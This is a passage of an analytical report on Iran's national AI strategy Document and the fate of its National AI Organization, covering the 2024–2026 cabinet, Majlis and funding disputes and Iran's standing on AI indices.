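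Ameli's main concern was whether anyone would carry out the Document. He said the president personally guaranteed its implementation. He also pointed to bodies the SCCR had created earlier, including the Vice Presidency for Science and the National Elites Foundation, which supports gifted students and researchers. He said these bodies have large budgets and no trouble getting money or staff. Because the new organization was "national", its head would rank as a vice president and sit in the cabinet.

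Ameli's argument from past bodies has some force, since it shows that the Majlis does fund bodies the SCCR creates. But he cited only bodies that got funding, and without a list of those that didn't, his examples can't show how often this happens.

His guarantee was weaker still, because it depended on the president's interest in the subject. On the day the interview appeared, Iran had a caretaker president and was three days from a run-off election. Neither candidate had chaired the session that created the organization or promised to keep it. Farhikhtegan wrote in its headline that the organization was waiting for the ninth president.

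The text, as Farhikhtegan summarised it, is also hard to reconcile with the rank Ameli described. The vice president for science proposes the head of the organization, and the president appoints that person for a renewable four-year term. A head nominated by a vice president is unlikely to act as that vice president's equal in cabinet. The organization would also answer to the SCCR for its results, because its head must report every year to the headquarters that oversees the SCCR's Comprehensive Scientific Map on how far the Document's goals and indicator values have been met.

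The same passage calls the head the highest executive officer of "the center". This may be the newspaper's mistake, or it may be left over from a draft in which the National AI Center was to do the job, before the drafters decided on an organization and changed the name in most places.

Bokaei worried about what would happen if the organization did get its money. If sanctions hit a body that held all the country's AI resources, he argued, specialists would avoid working with it. It would have spent a great deal and have nobody to cooperate with, which he would consider a failure. If the organization instead passed the money on to companies and universities, different managers would try different things, and some would succeed even if others failed. He admitted that this approach had drawbacks, mainly scattered effort and duplicated work.

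He wanted the organization to regulate the field, build healthy relations between ministries and leave projects to others, much as the Vice Presidency for Science does. He made an exception for national computing infrastructure, which the organization could help build. ITRC had an AI bill on its agenda. The bill would go to the Majlis, so the institute had another way to influence national policy after losing the contest over the Document.

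The sanctions argument is sound, but distributing the money would do more to reduce the damage than to prevent it. A company that takes grants from a sanctioned organization risks being sanctioned too, though it would still have its own equipment and staff if the organization were lost.

Whether to concentrate computing power or spread it among companies depends on what Iran wants to build. If an Nvidia A100, the processor Bokaei used to compare Iran with OpenAI, costs around $12,000, the whole $86 million would buy about 7,000 of them, before any premium for evading export controls and with nothing left for buildings, electricity or salaries. Divided among fifty companies, that is about 140 processors each. A company could use these to train or adapt small models, and Bokaei was right that lighter models can run on local infrastructure. But it could not build the large multimodal models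 in the second goal of the SCCR's Document, which need thousands of processors working together in one place. That goal therefore requires some of the concentration Bokaei warned against.

Ameli agreed that money was short. He said Iran had not invested heavily in AI, and that with enough investment and creative people the state could carry out every priority in the text. For comparison, he said South Korea had put $180 billion into its digital programme for 2020 to 2025. That figure is closer to the size of South Korea's whole post-pandemic recovery plan, which included the digital programme.

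Neither man could settle the matter, because the organization did not yet have a charter defining its powers. The cabinet was still drafting one under Pezeshkian, according to *Iran vice president for science says cabinet drafting charter of National AI*, a report from CISTC, the Vice Presidency's centre for international cooperation. By then Hossein Afshin, the new vice president for science, was saying the organization would plan and oversee AI work rather than intervene directly, which is close to what Bokaei had asked for.

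## The handover to the Pezeshkian administration and what followed

The SCCR notified the Document on 20 July 2024, two weeks after Masoud Pezeshkian was elected president and ten days before he took the oath. The outgoing government left its successor to carry out the ten-year policy. Pezeshkian also inherited a three-week-old organization and became chair of the council that had created both it and the Document.

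The Document's goals were broad enough for almost any government to accept, but the National AI Organization needed money, staff and powers that other offices already had. Most of the argument over the next two years was about the organization.

### The first months

Pezeshkian's first official act was to appoint Mohammad Reza Aref as first vice president, according to ABC News' *Iran's supreme leader endorses reformist Pezeshkian as new president*. Aref has a doctorate in engineering from Stanford and had held the same post from 2001 to 2005. Pezeshkian then appointed Hossein Afshin, a professor of mechanical engineering at Sharif University of Technology, as vice president for science.

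Recorded Future lists Aref as chairman of the National AI Organization and its steering council, and Afshin as the organization's secretary. Under Raisi, the steering council's secretary also ran the AI body. If Pezeshkian kept that arrangement, Afshin was in practice running both the organization and the Vice Presidency. There is no sign that in those months he nominated the separate head the Document called for.

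Khamenei backed the organization early. In August 2024 he told the new administration that Raisi's "good initiative" on AI "unfortunately remains unfinished", and advised that the organization continue it under the president's direct supervision. *Iran's Supreme Leader Khamenei* (2024), a translation by MEMRI, a Washington institute that follows Middle Eastern media, gives his reasoning. He expected an international regulator for AI, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and warned that countries that had not mastered the technology's "different layers" by then would have to ask permission to use it. Because Aref held the chair, the president's supervision was already less direct than Khamenei wanted.

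Other offices treated the organization as if it were already operating. On 15 October 2024 Iran's Information Technology Council gave it two months to present the requirements for a very large national database for AI. But in December Afshin announced that the cabinet was still drafting the organization's charter.

The late charter is odd, because Recorded Future also reports that the SCCR reviewed the organization's statutes, with 18,000 supporting documents, before approving it in June. The review was meant to ensure that the project was not "tainted by Western influence". Perhaps the council saw only a draft, or the new cabinet wanted a different text. Afshin's preference for a planning body makes the second explanation plausible. CISTC reports that he also promised to keep state-owned companies out of fields where private technology firms were doing well.

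In January 2025 Pezeshkian told the SCCR that any delay in developing AI would be "damaging and irreparable". Two months later Tasnim, a semi-official news agency, raised the possibility that the government would dissolve the organization.

### The headquarters of May 2025

The government effectively shelved the organization on 13 May 2025, ten months after its inauguration. In its place, the government approved a "Headquarters for the Development of AI Technology" under the Vice Presidency for Science, according to *Control Over Innovation*, a report by Filterwatch, a project that monitors internet policy in Iran.

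This was close to the arrangement before Raisi's order. The Vice Presidency had launched an AI headquarters in 2023. It is unclear whether that headquarters had closed or the cabinet was giving it a new status. Abdolhasan Bahrami, the official in charge of the Vice Presidency's headquarters, presented the AI headquarters as new. In bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025), he said that adding AI and cybersecurity would bring the number of headquarters from eight to ten, and that the two would start work once the president issued a directive.

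Afshin's remarks are the best guide to the government's reasoning. CISTC's *Vice President* covers a visit he made around Iran's Journalists' Day (8 August), probably in 2025. In it, he called his office the main authority for drafting and approving AI strategies, and said it wrote the policies and submitted them through the relevant legal channels. This was probably an accurate description of who was doing the work in 2025, but it was legally wrong, because the SCCR had approved the national strategy and the Vice Presidency was one of the offices the SCCR instructed.

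The case for the headquarters was also practical. Iran had little money for AI, and a second set of managers would have used up some of it. Afshin already held the senior posts in both places. But a vice president cannot give orders to ministers, so a headquarters under Afshin would have had trouble making them divide up the work. In 2023, Iranian researchers had identified this division of work as the main problem.

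It is unclear how the SCCR reacted or whether it agreed to the change. Pezeshkian chaired both the council that had created the organization and the cabinet that shelved it. Although SCCR decisions carry formal weight, the cabinet was able to set this one aside for more than a year.

The headquarters also produced its own plan, which Filterwatch describes as a 23-page "National AI Development Program" with 15 lines of action, meant to guide the work until the state settled who was in charge. Filterwatch dates the plan to August 2024, nine months before the cabinet approved the headquarters. The older headquarters may have written it, but the correct date is more likely August 2025, because by then there was an open dispute over who was in charge.

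### The Majlis bill

The Majlis then approved the outline of a National AI Bill. Filterwatch dates the vote to 17 May 2025, four days after the cabinet's decision. *AI on the Legal Balance*, Farajpour and Gunkel's comparison of AI law in five jurisdictions, gives a date equivalent to 16 May. That was a Friday, when the Majlis does not normally sit, so Filterwatch's date is more likely to be right.

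The vote showed that a majority of members wanted the organization back, but a vote on a bill's outline has no legal force, and Bahrami was still preparing to open the headquarters eight days later. Filterwatch therefore overstates the result when it writes that the vote effectively overruled the government. The members then sent the bill to the Majlis's industries and mines commission, which worked on the details.

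The two main articles came back to the floor in October 2025. On 15 October members approved a national steering council for AI, chaired by the president. On 26 October they approved the organization itself as an independent body under the president, a vote that Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025) also records. The stated aim was to organize and develop the country's AI "ecosystem" and, through the president's supervision, to ensure that government bodies worked together.

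*Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*, from the Iranian news agency IMNA, gives more of the October text. The president would appoint the organization's head. Within three months of the law's enactment, the organization would have to write its statute with eight other offices, including the Vice Presidency, the planning and budget organization and the education ministry, and send it to the cabinet for approval.

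The bill then took almost another year, during which the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran’s Pezeshkian Recently Met Supreme Leader Khamenei, State Media Says* reports that a strike on the first day, 28 February 2026, killed Ali Khamenei, and that his son succeeded him. Ali Khamenei, who had set the top-ten goal and asked for an organization under the president, died before the bill passed. In July 2026, Farajpour and Gunkel still described some of the bill's articles as awaiting a second reading.

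On 13 September 2026, Al-Alam, the Iranian state's Arabic-language news channel, reported that Majlis speaker Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf had sent the finished 12-article law to Pezeshkian for implementation. Article 2 establishes the National AI Organization as an independent body under the president's supervision, along with a secretariat for the steering council. The organization was in Article 3 of the October 2025 version, so the drafters probably merged or renumbered the opening articles.

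### What a law adds to an SCCR decision

The Guardian Council had approved the law before it reached the president. The council, a body of clerics and jurists, checks every Majlis law against the constitution and Islamic law, but it does not review SCCR decisions.

The president also cannot refuse a law. JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025) describes a case from July 2025. The Majlis passed the IAEA law with 221 votes from the 223 members present, and Pezeshkian signed it the following week under Article 123 of the constitution, which requires the president to sign any law the Majlis has properly passed. If a president does not sign, the speaker can have the law published without the signature.

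More importantly, the organization is now protected from the cabinet. Under the constitution, cabinet decrees may not contradict a law, and the speaker of parliament checks that they don't. A decree like the one of May 2025 could now be challenged on that ground. The single article of June 2024 did not provide this protection.

The law does not seem to provide new money. According to Al-Alam's summary, Article 2 forms the organization from existing facilities, funds and staff. This is likely because the constitution bars members of the Majlis from proposing new spending without saying how to pay for it, and using "existing resources" easily avoids that requirement. Much of the money and staff for AI is in the Vice Presidency, so Afshin's office would have to give some of it up. If the final law kept the October wording, the same office also helps write the statute.

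The law mostly confirms one part of the Document. It gives a statutory basis to the steering council and the organization, which the SCCR created and the cabinet then shelved. The October text drops the Vice Presidency's role in nominating the organization's head and makes the president chair of the steering council, a job Pezeshkian had given to Aref.

The published summaries mention no change to the vision, the seven goals, the indicators or the 1412 deadline. It is less clear whether the head must still report to the SCCR each year. An organization that answers to the president under a Majlis law could reasonably question that requirement.

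Farajpour and Gunkel wanted the Majlis to use the second reading to add risk categories for AI systems, rules on who pays for harm, and a duty to explain automated decisions. The summaries of the law mention none of these. The Document has none in enforceable form either, and they judge that it lacks both binding legal structure and any means of enforcement. That is compatible with the SCCR's claim that its decisions are equal to law, because the Document instructs state offices but gives a citizen harmed by an algorithm no basis for a court claim.

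By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a new head or an approved statute. The three-month deadline, if the final text kept it, had not quite run out.

### Money spent

In April 2025 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put Iran's investment in AI at less than $50 million, compared with about $20 billion in Saudi Arabia and $1.4 billion in the United Arab Emirates. Filterwatch uses Hashemi's figure in its own assessment, so it does not provide an independent estimate. Recorded Future puts the Saudi budget at only about $2 billion, which would still be forty times Iran's.

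A few months later Afshin gave a very different number. In the same remarks in which he claimed authority over AI policy, he said spending had risen from under $100 million "until last year" to about $800 million. The two officials roughly agree on the starting point, but it is unclear whether spending had really grown at least eightfold.

The published items add up to far less than Afshin's total of $800 million. Filterwatch lists 4 trillion tomans for the Vice Presidency in the 2025 budget bill, and 5.6 trillion in loans from the National Development Fund to technology companies, with another 1.5 trillion planned. These total roughly $133 million at the rate bne IntelliNews used in May 2025, about 83,000 tomans to the dollar. In January 2025 the fund had also agreed to $15.6 million in grants and $100 million in loans for AI. Adding that package, which probably overlaps with the other loans,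 gives about $250 million, less than a third of Afshin's total. Some of the loans may also have gone to companies outside AI.

Afshin may have been counting private investment or money the state had promised but not yet paid. Without a breakdown, the $800 million is best treated as a claim about money committed.

There are no public accounts for the National AI Organization, so nobody outside the government can tell how much of its announced budget it received. The size of that budget is also uncertain. It was reported as 5,000 billion tomans at the launch, but Recorded Future also found figures of 3,500 billion tomans and $50 million.

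### What the state has built

The money did pay for some computing hardware. In December 2024 Afshin promised that Iran's most advanced system of graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, would be running by May 2025, mainly for private companies and universities. A pilot opened at Pardis Technology Park that month. Afshin later postponed bringing all the processors online until late September, and in Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* he allowed for a further slight delay "due to the country's circumstances", presumably meaning the war with Israel in June 2025.

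In March 2025, Afshin's office also unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform built with Sharif University. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that the designers wanted it to keep working during internet disruptions, and that the full release was due by March 2026. Afshin said the launch made Iran a member of the global AI club. Farhikhtegan reviewed comments from people in the field after the ceremony and concluded that the country still had a long way to go. The war began just before the full release was due, and it is unclear whether the platform was released on time.

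Filterwatch argues that the state has made the most progress in the courts and the security services. Its main example is Tenad, a judicial system trained on more than 110 million rulings, which is meant to help judges find conflicting decisions. A system trained on past rulings may repeat whatever was unfair in them.

Tenad is weak evidence about the Document, though, because the judiciary has its own "transformation document" and the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution did not address the letter of July 2024 to it. The Document lists privacy and data security among its principles, although Filterwatch also suggests that it treats rights such as privacy as potential obstacles. Farajpour and Gunkel make the stronger criticism that nobody can enforce these principles.

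### Iran's standing on the Document's indicators

Few of the Document's five-year target values are public. Filterwatch reports one, 50,000 "person-courses" of AI training for employees (one person taking one course counts as one), and calls it negligible. The Majlis's research centre expects AI to affect 20% of existing jobs. Iran has about 24 million people in work, so the target amounts to roughly one course for every hundred workers affected.

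Iran ranked 91st of 193 countries in the Oxford Insights readiness index for 2024, up three places from 2023. This ranking is more a baseline than a result, because the Document was only a few months old. Surprisingly, one of Iran's lowest scores was for "vision", which depends on whether a country has a national AI strategy. Iran had just issued one, so the assessors probably did not count it.

The government has noticed the problem, and in the Iranian year 1404 (March 2025 to March 2026) ITRC published a report on the difficulties of this index and on how "data diplomacy" could raise Iran's position. Better reporting might well gain Iran a few places without any change in how its ministries use AI. Afshin cited scientific output when he discussed Iran's world ranking.

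Farajpour and Gunkel's own index is harsher. They scored each jurisdiction from 0 to 3 on eleven features of AI regulation, using official texts up to July 2026. The European Union got 30 points out of 33, China 19, the United States and Canada 12 each, and Iran 5. The index measures legal rules, so it is a poor guide to research or industry, and they did all the scoring themselves. In a decision that bears directly on the Document, they gave Iran only one point for an independent supervisory body because the bill was not yet in force and the organization had not been formed in practice. However, Mokhber had inaugurated the organization two years earlier, and Recorded Future had found its building on Molla Sadra Street in Tehran.

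Iran has done somewhat better on the goal of international cooperation. The Document gives priority to "aligned" countries and the Muslim world, and in July 2026 Iran became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese initiative, according to Press TV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Joining requires little of Iran, and it is not yet clear whether membership will bring it chips or joint research.

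Two of the organization head's annual reports to the SCCR should have been due by July 2026, but neither is public. At the start of December 2026, Press TV's *Pezeshkian urges practical deployment of AI to boost productivity* (2026) reported that Pezeshkian was still calling for practical uses of AI to raise productivity.
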